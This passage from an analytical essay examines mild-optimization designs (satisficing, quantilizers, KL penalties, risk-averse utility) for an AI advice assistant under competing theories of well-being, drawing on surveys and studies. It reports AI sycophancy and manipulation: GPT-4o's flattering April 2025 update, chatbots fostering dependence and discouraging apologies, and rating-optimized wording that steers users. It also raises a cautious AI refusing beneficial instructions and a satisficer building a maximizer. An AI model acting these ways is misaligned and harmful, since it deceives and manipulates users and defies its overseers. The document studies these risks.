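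*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) turns thresholds into a planning method. The user names several quantities and an aspiration set, the range of acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopping agent could aim for ten oranges or apples in any combination at no more than one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. Dima and colleagues say that "any trade-offs are built into the aspiration set itself", so the user still has to settle them.

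The agent needs a model of how its actions change the world. It first looks for reference policies whose results surround an acceptable point, and with three quantities it needs four of them. After each step, it sets new targets for the rest of the task so that they average out to the original target. Suppose the man has an even chance of getting the better-paid job, and the target for D is 2. The assistant could aim for a total of 3 if he gets the job and 1 if he doesn't. If the reference policies can reach the aspiration set, the method guarantees that the expected totals fall inside it.

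Many actions usually remain acceptable at each step. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them partly at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They also suggest favouring actions close to a default policy learned from people, with closeness measured by KL divergence. They advise against maximizing any of these safety criteria.

The paper doesn't discuss well-being, but a designer could use H, D and O as the three quantities. But the guarantee would cover only averages. A policy that picks C one time in seven and D1 the rest of the time has expected scores of about 2.3, 3.7 and 1. It meets a threshold of 1 on every theory, yet one man in seven ends up with the dependent life.

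The same framework offers a remedy, because one of the quantities can be the probability of an event. The designer could require at most a 1% chance of leaving the man worse off on any theory. This would rule out the policy that mixes C and D1, but the designer would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Theories as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, which analysts at the RAND Corporation recommend for long-term policy. Under this rule, a government chooses a policy that does acceptably well across many plausible forecasts, rather than the one that is best on a single forecast. The RAND analysts also want policies to do well on different measures of value. Mogensen and Thorstad leave out those measures for simplicity, so their arguments don't directly address rival theories of well-being, though some of them carry over.

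A forecast is like a voter choosing among policies. Under plurality voting, each voter names one favourite. If 60% favour a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, the mix wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter approves every acceptable option, so listing a second version doesn't split the mix's support. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting. This matters for an assistant because anyone can divide a course of advice into many slightly different versions.

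The advantage depends on a fixed threshold. RAND analysts usually measure an option's regret, or how far it falls short of the best one available. Suppose the assistant accepts a course only if its regret is at most 5 on every theory. With all five courses available, the best H is 10, and only B passes. Without C, the best H is 6, and A, B, D1 and E all pass. An assistant that discovered more intense pleasures would therefore start rejecting ordinary good advice, even if it never recommended those pleasures. A threshold based on the man's present life avoids this.

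Counting votes also makes the result depend on which theories the designer lists. If the designer enters tranquillity, momentary pleasure and satisfaction with life as three kinds of hedonism, hedonism gets three votes. Requiring a course to be acceptable on every theory avoids this problem, because duplicates make no difference. But any one theory can then rule out a course, and a theory on which relying on a machine for advice is always bad would rule out all five.

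### Building a maximizer and settling for less

Armstrong's title points to a weakness in satisficing. A satisficer that needs an expected score of 9 can reach it by building a maximizer or becoming one. Either step may produce a score well above 9, and the rule doesn't forbid either.

Thresholds on every theory weaken this objection. An assistant that foresaw a maximizer of H picking C would reject the plan, because C fails on D and O. It could still hand the man over to a system that maximizes all three estimated scores, and that system would favor courses whose scores are overestimated. Upper limits would help. An aspiration set that requires H to be between 1 and 4, for example, rules out a maximizer expected to exceed 4. But that limit would also rule out B, which a hedonist would see as a needless loss.

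Satisficing can also permit an option that is needlessly bad. Suppose a sixth course scores 1, 1 and 1. It passes a threshold of 1, although A is better on every theory. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that meeting the threshold need only be necessary, not sufficient, for a reasonable choice. A second rule can then exclude any option that is worse than another in every respect.

That reply works, but it brings back some optimization, since the assistant has to keep searching after it finds an acceptable course. A designer can limit the search, for example by having the assistant draw ten acceptable courses from B, discard any that is worse than another of the ten on every theory, and pick at random from the rest. No course would then be more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the assistant drew one acceptable course and took it.

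### Diminishing returns instead of thresholds

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different way to make extreme outcomes less attractive. The research organization wants developers to train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. If m is the AI's wealth, its utility is

u(m) = 1 − exp(−αm),

which never exceeds 1. The purpose is to make an AI with bad goals prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover. At α = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

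Such an AI still maximizes expected utility. In discussing the proposal, Forethought said this distinguishes it from a quantilizer, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Because utility always rises with wealth, the AI never chooses an option that is worse in every respect. Forethought also argues that the AI would have no obvious reason to abandon its preferences, since they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and no series of bets could exploit it.

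The proposal concerns money and other resources, but a designer could apply the same formula to H, D and O and add up the results. At α = 1, this ranks the five courses in the order A, D1, B, E, C. The ranking always matches the one from Hahami and colleagues' rule with β = 1/α. The formula also limits how much an overestimate can raise a course's total. If a faulty measure raised H from 2 to 1,000, the total would rise by less than 0.14. The heavy-tailed errors that defeat a KL penalty would therefore have little effect, provided they only exaggerated how good a course was.

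Losses have no such limit, and Forethought warns against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only goal is welfare. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse.

An adviser with the same preferences would be too timid to be much use. On the hedonist's figures, the talk with the man's brother gains 2 if it goes well and loses 8 if it goes badly. An assistant that maximized expected H would recommend the talk if the chance of a rupture were below 20%. With diminishing returns, the chance would have to be below 13% at α = 0.1 and below about 1 in 3,400 at α = 1.

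## Typical human lives as the reference, and the disagreement they already contain

Someone has to decide what B contains before using a quantilizer, a KL penalty or a search that draws from B. A natural choice is the range of lives that people lead, so that the assistant only helps the man towards a life that some people already have. This choice would support the proposal if the theories mostly agreed about such lives.

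### The case for staying near familiar lives

Natural selection adapted people to their surroundings, and people have since spent thousands of years changing those surroundings to suit themselves. Some AI safety researchers infer that the world as it is suits people far better than a random arrangement would, so most large changes would make it worse. They add that nobody has much evidence about unfamiliar lives, and one that sounds good may turn out not to be. If such a life were easy to reach and predictably good, someone would probably be living it already.

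A toy model shows why the size of a change matters. Suppose a life has twenty features, such as sleep, money and company, each with a best setting. The life gets worse in proportion to the square of its distance from those settings. Now suppose the features change in a random direction.

| Size of the change, relative to the distance from the best life | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 41% |
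| One half | 14% |
| Equal | 1% |
| Double or more | 0% |

Small random changes to a life help nearly half the time, but large ones almost never do. As in Neth's example, a contented man has more to lose than a miserable one. The change that had a 1% chance of helping one person has a 14% chance of helping someone twice as far from the best life.

But an assistant doesn't choose its advice at random, and random changes wouldn't divide the theories much anyway. A change that ruined the man's health, income and friendships would lower H, D and O together. The model is therefore a reason to fear changes that are harmful according to every theory, whereas the theories disagree about changes that someone has selected because they raise one score. People also shaped their surroundings mostly by acting on what they wanted, so the argument works best for desire theory. Natural selection favoured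 survival and reproduction, and would have favoured anxiety wherever anxious people left more children.

### A typical message, a typical choice or a typical life

"Typical" could describe each thing the assistant tells the man, each choice he then makes, or the life those choices add up to. As with the twenty reassuring evenings, ordinary messages can add up to an untypical life, even if the assistant only leans one way. Suppose that each evening a friend is equally likely to suggest that he write or that he go out, independently of other evenings. Over 180 evenings, friends would suggest writing about 90 times. An assistant one and a half times as likely as a friend to suggest it would do so about 135 times. The chance of friends suggesting it at least that often is less than one in a billion.

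A reviewer who read only one conversation would notice nothing odd, yet the man could end the six months with no company except the assistant's. Checking each choice separately would also miss this, because staying in to write on any one day is ordinary.

A typical life also contains untypical messages. Suppose one evening conversation in 500 is of a rare kind, such as a friend telling him that his wife is having an affair or that he should see a doctor tomorrow. About 30% of six-month periods would include at least one such conversation, and forty years would include about 29. An assistant that kept to common messages would leave out all of these conversations, which may be the ones that matter most.

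Judging whole lives avoids both problems, but few lives are typical in every respect. If a typical life must fall in the middle 90% on each of twenty independent features, only 12% of lives qualify. The designer therefore has to say which features matter and how many unusual ones to allow, and a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would pick different features.

### Typical of whom

The reference group could be everyone alive, people in the man's country, unpublished novelists with insomnia, or the man himself over the past ten years. A narrow group fits him better, but it gives the designer fewer lives to learn from, and its members may share his problems. If most novelists with insomnia sleep badly for life, an assistant that keeps his life close to theirs will keep him tired.

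People's priorities also vary with their circumstances. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 members of the public in the UK and the US to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happiness, and healthier people were more likely to choose health. A designer's estimate of the usual balance between the two would therefore depend on whether it came from a happy group or a healthy one.

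The date of the records matters too, because the typical woman's life has changed a great deal since 1950. A reference built from old records would make some freedoms look new and dangerous.

### Typical or untypical, agreed or disputed

Whether a life is typical and whether the theories agree about it are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | The theories agree | The theories disagree |
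|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | Taking antibiotics for a painful infection | A friend's kind lie about a bad novel |
| **Untypical** | Years of solitary confinement | A lifetime in a machine that produces pleasant experiences |

The proposal assumes that in most options, either the life is typical and the theories agree about it, or it is untypical and they disagree. If there are many exceptions, restricting an assistant to typical lives is a poor way to keep it where the theories agree. The assistant would also never suggest untypical improvements that all the theories favour.

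The difference between the rows measures how much staying typical reduces disagreement. If the theories disagree about 17% of both typical and untypical options, an option's typicality doesn't help predict whether they agree on it. If they disagree about 17% of typical options and 60% of untypical ones, staying typical removes most of the disagreement. Even then, a quantilizer can multiply the disagreement in B by up to 1/q.

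Nobody has counted the options in each cell, but economists have studied how often people would choose something other than what they expect to make them happiest. Their results give a rough measure of the top right cell, at least for hedonism and desire theory.

### When people choose what they expect to make them less happy

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave pairs of options to 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 Cornell students. One pair resembles the man's choice about the better-paid job. One job pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep, and the other pays $140,000 and allows about 6. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, though some answered only one of these questions.

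The answers matched 83% of the time on average. The share who would choose against their own prediction depended heavily on the decision.

| Decision | Respondents | Choice and prediction differ | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Sleep or income | National sample | 8% | 7% choose income but expect to be happier with sleep |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 13% | 12% choose income but expect to be happier with sleep |
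| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the fare | Students | 17% | 12% save the fare but expect to be happier at home |
| Sleep or income | Students | 24% | 23% choose income but expect to be happier with sleep |
| Selective college or sociable one | Students | 25% | 22% choose the selective college but expect to be happier at the sociable one |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 38% | 35% choose the career but expect to be happier with the passion |

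The student figures leave out people who expected to be equally happy either way.

If we treat people's choices as a rough sign of what they want and their predictions of happiness as a rough sign of pleasure, desire theory and hedonism agree about fruit and often disagree about careers. Predicted happiness matched choice least well in scenarios based on important decisions that students said they had recently made. It explained 56% of the variation in choices between an apple and an orange, but only 24% in choices between a passion and a career. People make far more choices like the first, but nobody needs an assistant for them. The man consults his assistant about his novel and his job, which are typical concerns and also among the most disputed.

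Some of the mismatch could be random error, but that would not explain why the mismatches mostly run in one direction. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it. Respondents might also have given different answers because two similar questions in a row seemed to call for them. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by asking some people only one of the questions. The gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so this effect may account for about a third of the gap. When the researchers asked the students about any mismatches in their answers, only 7% called them mistakes and 23% thought they would regret them.

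The mismatch rate also depends on the terms of the offer. Some Denver patients compared an easier, well-paid career with one that promised fame after death, at three salaries. About 12% gave mismatched answers at each salary, but among those whose answers changed consistently with pay, 22% gave mismatched answers at one or more salaries. An assistant that could adjust the terms would find disagreement in people who showed none at the first offer.

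Other surveys found similar or better agreement. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) reports that the same method gave 84% to 90% agreement among low-income South Africans. It also describes a study in which about 90% of American respondents seemed to aim for the highest well-being they could report.

All these figures concern how two options rank against each other. Both jobs might leave the man better off than he is now on every theory, so a mismatch rate of 17% is compatible with much better agreement on whether an option makes someone better or worse off.

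### A real decision with high stakes

Hypothetical choices may differ from real ones. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2013), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues studied 561 students from 23 American medical schools. The students had just submitted their rankings of residency programmes, the hospital posts in which new doctors train for three to seven years. A central system uses the rankings to assign the posts, and its design gives students good reason to rank honestly. The students had thought about the decision for months and could no longer change it.

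The researchers asked each student how happy and how satisfied they expected to be at each of their top four programmes. The students also rated each programme on nine features, including prestige, location, stress and career prospects. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature carried in the rankings and in expected well-being.

The results line up with the three kinds of agreement from the first section:

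- *Direction*: no feature that counted in a programme's favour by one measure counted against it by the other.
- *Order*: when the researchers compared two programmes at a time, choice and expected well-being often picked the same one.
- *Size*: the trade-offs between features differed a good deal. Prestige and the wishes of a partner counted for more in the rankings than in expected well-being, while social life and the feeling that life is worthwhile counted for less.

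Suppose a student ranks programmes by giving prestige a weight of 3 and social life a weight of 1, but both contribute equally to the student's happiness, with a weight of 1 each. These weights are invented. A programme with two more points of prestige and one more of social life than another scores higher on both measures. A programme with one more point of prestige and two fewer of social life scores higher in the ranking by 3 − 2 = 1, but lower on happiness by 2 − 1 = 1. If most real alternatives resemble the first programme, the two measures will usually agree. But an assistant that searches thousands of programmes for the highest ranking score will find more programmes like the second.

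The researchers regard the differences they found as lower bounds, because students answered the questions about well-being soon after reporting their rankings and may have tried to be consistent. The students were also all near the start of one demanding profession. Even so, this is the best evidence here on a real decision, and it suggests that premise 1 is much more reliable about direction than about size.

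### Giving up happiness for something else

Even when people's choices closely match their predictions about which life would be happier, happiness may not be their main reason for choosing. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos pass on an analogy from a reviewer. If asked which of two lives would make them smile more, most people would probably name the life they prefer, but it wouldn't follow that their main goal is to smile. Similarly, people may want a life for its friendships or achievements and expect to be happy because they would have what they wanted.

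They therefore stated in their own survey how happy each life would be. Nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US compared pairs in which one life had more happiness, satisfaction or sense of purpose, and the other had more income, health, family, career success or education. Some pairs were single sentences and others were short portraits. In one pair, Michael is strong and never ill but grumpy and anxious, and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease and is in moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and rates his happiness at 8.

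About 60% of answers to the brief descriptions and about two-thirds of answers to the longer portraits favoured the life with more subjective well-being. Health was the main exception. In the brief British version, only 31% would choose a satisfying life over a healthy one, while 77% would choose it over career success. Each respondent saw five pairs, and in the brief version fewer than 20% picked the life with more satisfaction or purpose every time.

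The 60% and 83% figures measure different things. Adler and colleagues made happiness conflict with another good in every pair, so their figure describes what people want when the two conflict, not how often they do. A separate group judged how believable the lives were, and for nearly every life, fewer than 20% thought it unlikely. People evidently know of happy people in poor health and miserable people in good jobs.

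Unemployment is a common example. Adler and colleagues cite a finding that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but their mood is no worse because they spend more time on things they enjoy. A hedonist who looks only at mood would see little harm in losing a job, while someone who judges well-being by life satisfaction would see a lot.

The survey also shows that the balance between goods depends on the reference group. With the brief descriptions, people with three or more children were about 10 percentage points less likely than childless people to choose the happier life. In the UK, people in the highest income band were 10 points less likely to do so than people in the lowest. A base distribution drawn from prosperous parents would put less weight on happiness than one drawn from students.

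Benjamin and colleagues found a similar difference between periods. In a pilot question, most students preferred being born in 1990 to being born in 1950. Students who chose 1990 but expected to be happier in 1950 outnumbered those who chose 1950 but expected to be happier in 1990. Many also chose a world with the expanded freedoms women have gained, even though they expected to be happier in a world without those freedoms. Desire theory and hedonism can therefore disagree about which period's typical life to use as the reference.

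### Whether meaning and pleasure pull in opposite directions

Alexander treated happiness as a bundle of correlated things, including positive emotion and meaning. The blogger Alexey Guzey replied in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that these two are "perfectly negatively correlated", because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity. If he were right, the ellipse would slope downwards, and the theories would disagree throughout ordinary life.

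Guzey cites as evidence a chief executive who describes crushing stress and great passion for the work, and veterans who both hated and loved war. Both cases are ambiguous, since loving something is a positive emotion. He then draws other diagrams in which meaning and enjoyment rise together, and finally leaves the direction of the correlation open. His more modest conclusion, that anyone can pick examples to fit a preferred story, is harder to dispute.

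The Cornell data allow a partial check. The students rated each option on eleven aspects of life besides their own happiness, including sense of purpose. In a regression without happiness, one extra point of purpose goes with 0.21 extra points on the choice scale. With happiness included, the figure drops to 0.12, and one extra point of happiness goes with 0.46. By the arithmetic of linear regression, the drop equals 0.46 times the amount by which expected happiness rises with purpose when the other ten aspects are equal. That amount is therefore

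(0.21 − 0.12)/0.46 ≈ 0.2.

The students thus rated options that offered more purpose as also offering slightly more happiness, which rules out a perfect negative correlation among these options. These ratings are weak evidence about life in general, because students who like an option may rate it highly on everything, and none of the scenarios involved a war or a new company. The relationship could still turn negative at the extremes, where Guzey's examples come from.

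### What survey answers leave out

None of these studies measures H, D or O directly. Life satisfaction is the usual stand-in for fulfilled desire, but a person can be satisfied without getting what he wants, like the man who died believing that his novel was wonderful. Someone who gives up hope of publication may also become more satisfied because he expects less.

The wording of the question can also create agreement. In Denver, choices went against predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and against predicted happiness 17% of the time. Adler and colleagues point out that a question about which option would make someone "more satisfied with life, all things considered" may sound like a question about which option the person prefers. This may explain some of the closer match between choices and predicted life satisfaction.

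Choices are an imperfect sign of desires too. Many of Benjamin and colleagues' respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases this differed from the option they thought they would choose. Desire theorists who count informed or considered desires might favor the option respondents wanted themselves to choose. This disagreement within desire theory is larger than the average disagreement between choice and predicted happiness.

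A hedonist cares about the pleasure people will actually feel, and people may be bad at predicting their own happiness.

Objective-list theory is the hardest to test. A researcher can record whether someone has friends, health and an education, but still needs an agreed list of goods and a weight for each, and asking people doesn't settle either. Adler and colleagues asked respondents which life they would choose and which life was better, and the answers hardly differed. Those answers show what people think is good, but under objective-list theory nearly everyone could be wrong. The 17% mismatch is also between only two theories. If objective-list theory gave a different verdict in one in ten of the cases where the other two agree, all three would agree only about 75% of the time.

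### Five ordinary requests

Suppose the man brings the assistant five typical requests during his six months. The classification below assumes an objective list that includes health, friendship, knowledge and care for one's family.

| Request | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with his insomnia | Better | Better | Better |
| Help to drink less | Better over a year | Better, if his wish to stop outweighs his wish for a drink | Better |
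| Moving to another city for the better-paid job | Little change | Better | Worse, if he loses touch with his friends |
| An honest opinion of his bad novel | Worse | Better | Better |
| Whether to nurse his mother at home | Worse | Depends on what he most wants | Better |

The theories agree about the insomnia, and about the drinking if desire theory gives more weight to his considered wish. They disagree about the other three, though small changes in the facts would change that. For example, every theory would favor the move if the new job cheered him up and his closest friends already lived in the new city.

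Five invented requests can't show how often theories of well-being disagree, but they suggest that the theories tend to agree when a user asks for relief from something bad, and often disagree when he has to give up one good thing for another. A designer could therefore let the assistant act more freely on requests for relief and more carefully on requests that involve a sacrifice.

### Letting the person decide

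The obvious reply is that the assistant should defer to the man wherever the theories disagree, describing what each option involves and then helping with whichever one he picks. Ordinary advisers often work this way, and the designer doesn't have to rank friendship against money.

But deference favors desire theory, or at least a version of it that trusts what people say they want. If he wants the better-paid job, the assistant helps him move, though an objective-list theorist may think he is losing something more valuable. If he wants the truth about his novel, the assistant tells him, though a hedonist sees only the pain. If he would rather not nurse his mother, the assistant helps him find a care home.

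The other two theories can still support deference as a means to something else. A hedonist can say that people usually know what they enjoy. An objective-list theorist can appeal to the value of liberty, as Parfit's sample list allows. In the Cornell data, control over one's life was among the aspects that helped explain choices even after accounting for happiness. Overruling the man would also cause resentment, which is bad on most theories.

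For a hedonist, though, this support depends on how well the assistant can predict pleasure. Suppose the man picks the more pleasant of two options 83% of the time, which generously assumes that his predictions are always correct. Suppose also that his errors and the assistant's are independent. When they disagree, the hedonist should side with whichever is more accurate overall. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, the man is right in about 68% of their disagreements. If it is right 90% of the time, he is right in only about 35%. So a hedonist's reasons for deference would weaken as assistants improved. In decisions about money, those reasons may already be weak, since people tend to choose more money than they predict would make them happiest.

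Similar reasoning appears in work on whether a machine should let people switch it off. A machine that is unsure what a person wants does well to let that person decide, but the argument weakens if the person often makes mistakes. An objective-list theorist could likewise argue that someone who chooses badly enough may gain more knowledge or friendship with less freedom.

Deference also requires deciding which of the man's wishes to follow. He may want a drink at nine in the evening and wish the next morning that he had refused it. The 28% gap between what people would choose and what they would want themselves to choose suggests that such conflicts are common. Adler and colleagues also found that happy people favour happiness and healthy people favour health, so a man who has grown used to being alone may undervalue company because he has little of it. Deferring to him would then leave him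 with little company.

The way the assistant asks a question also influences the answer. Benjamin and colleagues found that aspects of life listed earlier in a questionnaire carried more weight in explaining choices. An assistant that always mentioned salary before friends might sway his decision without saying anything false. Optimizing for his ratings could also lead it to choose wording that prompts him to request things he will rate highly, such as asking whether he would like some encouragement tonight. The designer could fix the wording in advance or have a separate system write the questions.

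After six months, some of his wishes will have come from the assistant. If using it has led him to prefer its company to his brother's, deferring to his wishes means helping him stay at home. The designer could prioritize wishes he stated before he first used the assistant, such as his wish to know if the novel was bad. That rule would protect him from wishes the assistant had created, but it would also discount anything he had learned about himself since then.

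## What small changes to real assistants did to their users

Developers have made small changes to real assistants, and researchers have compared how people respond to different versions. If the proposal is right, a small change should be good for users according to hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory, or at least not bad according to any of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

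On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

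Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose flattery makes up 2% of answers, three changes each add 1 point to flattery's score, and the penalty coefficient on KL divergence is β = 1. Any one change alone raises flattery to about 5%, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. All three together raise it to 29%, with a KL divergence of 0.55 nats. A reviewer who tested the changes separately would see little wrong with any of them.

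The combined update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

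Neither account gives a KL divergence or any other measure of how far the update moved from the previous model. The update may have been a small change that did a lot of harm, or a large one that looked small to reviewers. So we can't tell from this episode whether a tighter limit on how far the model could move would have prevented the problem.

The accounts don't measure users' well-being either, so we have to infer what each theory implies. The thumbs ratings are a proxy, U. Anger and other negative emotions count against the update under hedonism, impulsive actions count against it under a desire theory that gives priority to considered wishes, and insincere praise counts against it under an objective list theory that includes deception among the bad things. All three theories may therefore agree that the update was bad for many of the people it affected. If so, the proxy failed under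 all three, which can happen even where the theories always agree.

### Five doses of relationship-seeking

Randomized trials give better evidence about mild and strong settings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly the language model Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with its users, for example by joking, expressing simulated emotions or claiming to have lived through things. They multiplied a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, by a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1 and added the result to the model's internal activity. The model was coldest at −1, unchanged at 0 and warmest at +1.

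The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one dose and to conversations about either personal matters or government policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

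The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Point differences are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD means standard deviations. The last column is an inference, since Kirk and colleagues did not set out to test theories of well-being.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points | The proxy U |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, not significant | The proxy U |
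| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | Hedonism |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | Hedonism |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Hedonism and desire theory |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Desire theory |
| Social health after four weeks (loneliness and connection to others) | +0.04 SD, not significant | Objective-list theory, if friendship is on the list |

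The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Meanwhile, participants became sadder when each week's conversations ended, although they felt less understood by the model. A developer who collected ratings after one session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm assistant a month later.

The moderate dose of +0.5 was the most engaging, and it produced the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship in future. At +1, people found the model less appealing and became less attached to it, so the moderate dose was no safer than the strong one. Kirk and colleagues also compared their doses with 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about +0.28, not far below +0.5.

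This is only an indirect test of mild optimization, because a dose measures how strongly the model shows a trait, while optimization strength measures how selective an assistant is. Suppose the five doses were equally common in B and the assistant ranked them by how engaging they were. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 would pick +0.5, the most engaging dose, half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would always pick it, as would a maximizer. Harder optimization would therefore lead to a moderate dose and more attachment.

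The trial also illustrates why distance alone is a poor guide to how a change affects users. Doses of +0.5 and −0.5 change the model's internal activity by the same amount in opposite directions, but the warm dose, +0.5, produces more attachment. The article gives no KL divergence for any dose, so the two may still change the model's answers by different amounts.

About 23% of participants came to like the model less while becoming sadder about losing it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of policy. But the classification counts even slight drops in liking and slight rises in sadness. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

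Desire theorists could disagree about whether fulfilling a new wish for the model's company benefits these people, as they do about Parfit's addictive injection.

The well-being results are more reassuring, though they don't show a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely in either direction. People who discussed personal matters, as the man does in his evening conversations, ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

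### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

Suppose the man has quarrelled with his brother and asks whether he was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattering answers affect people in this position in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

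The researchers then asked participants whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. On a seven-point scale, participants were 0.49 points less willing to do these things after the real conversations with the flattering chatbot than after those with the critical one. The differences in the imagined disputes were 1.45 and 1.03 points. Participants in those disputes also wrote to the other person, and about 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

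People nevertheless rated the flattering answers more highly. In the real conversations, they rated the quality of those answers about 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. Optimizing for such ratings would favour the answers that made people less willing to repair a relationship.

The size of that effect depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose half of an assistant's answers to such questions are flattering and half are critical, U is the quality rating, and β is 0.5. Training would raise the flattering share to about 72%, with a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats. If the experimental results carried over, average willingness to repair relationships would fall by about 0.1 points. Mild optimization would keep the effect small, but it would still make people less willing to repair relationships, which would harm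 them if the repair was good for them.

Whether this was good for participants depends partly on the theory of well-being. Willingness to repair a relationship matters most directly on an objective-list theory that includes friendship. It matters on desire theory if the person wants to keep the relationship, and on hedonism if reconciling brings more pleasure than pain. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with participants to find out. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, either, and someone who was in the right may gain little by apologizing.

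The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. The critical chatbot may have made some people too willing to apologize.

Their tests of 11 existing models raise another problem for the proposal. These models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The flattering chatbot in the real conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do. If a developer used such an assistant as the reference model, the optimized model could stay very close to it and still flatter users far more than a base distribution of human advice would.

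### Longer studies from 2026

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants that fill some of these gaps. In one, the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks.

Flattery made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time, as the paper's title indicates. For a hedonist, the lower satisfaction counts against flattery. Weaker relationships would count against it on an objective list that includes friendship. A hedonist who approved of a single flattering answer might therefore agree with an objective-list theorist that several weeks of flattery are bad for the user. But how people feel about their relationships is only indirect evidence of whether those relationships got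 worse.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less interaction with other people.

A year is long enough for habits and friendships to change, but the study did not randomly assign users to a chatbot. People whose friendships were already weakening may have turned to Character.AI for company. The study corrects statistically for the 63% who did not return, but this correction depends on assumptions about why they left. The study also compares amounts of use, so it can't show whether a milder version of the service would have had a different effect.

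### What to measure after an update

Anderson and colleagues propose following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. They suggest asking about outcomes such as regret and using two established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale could roughly measure well-being under desire theory. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A designer could use its questions on positive emotion for hedonism and those on relationships and accomplishment for objective-list theory. Combining all the scores into one total would hide any disagreement between the theories.

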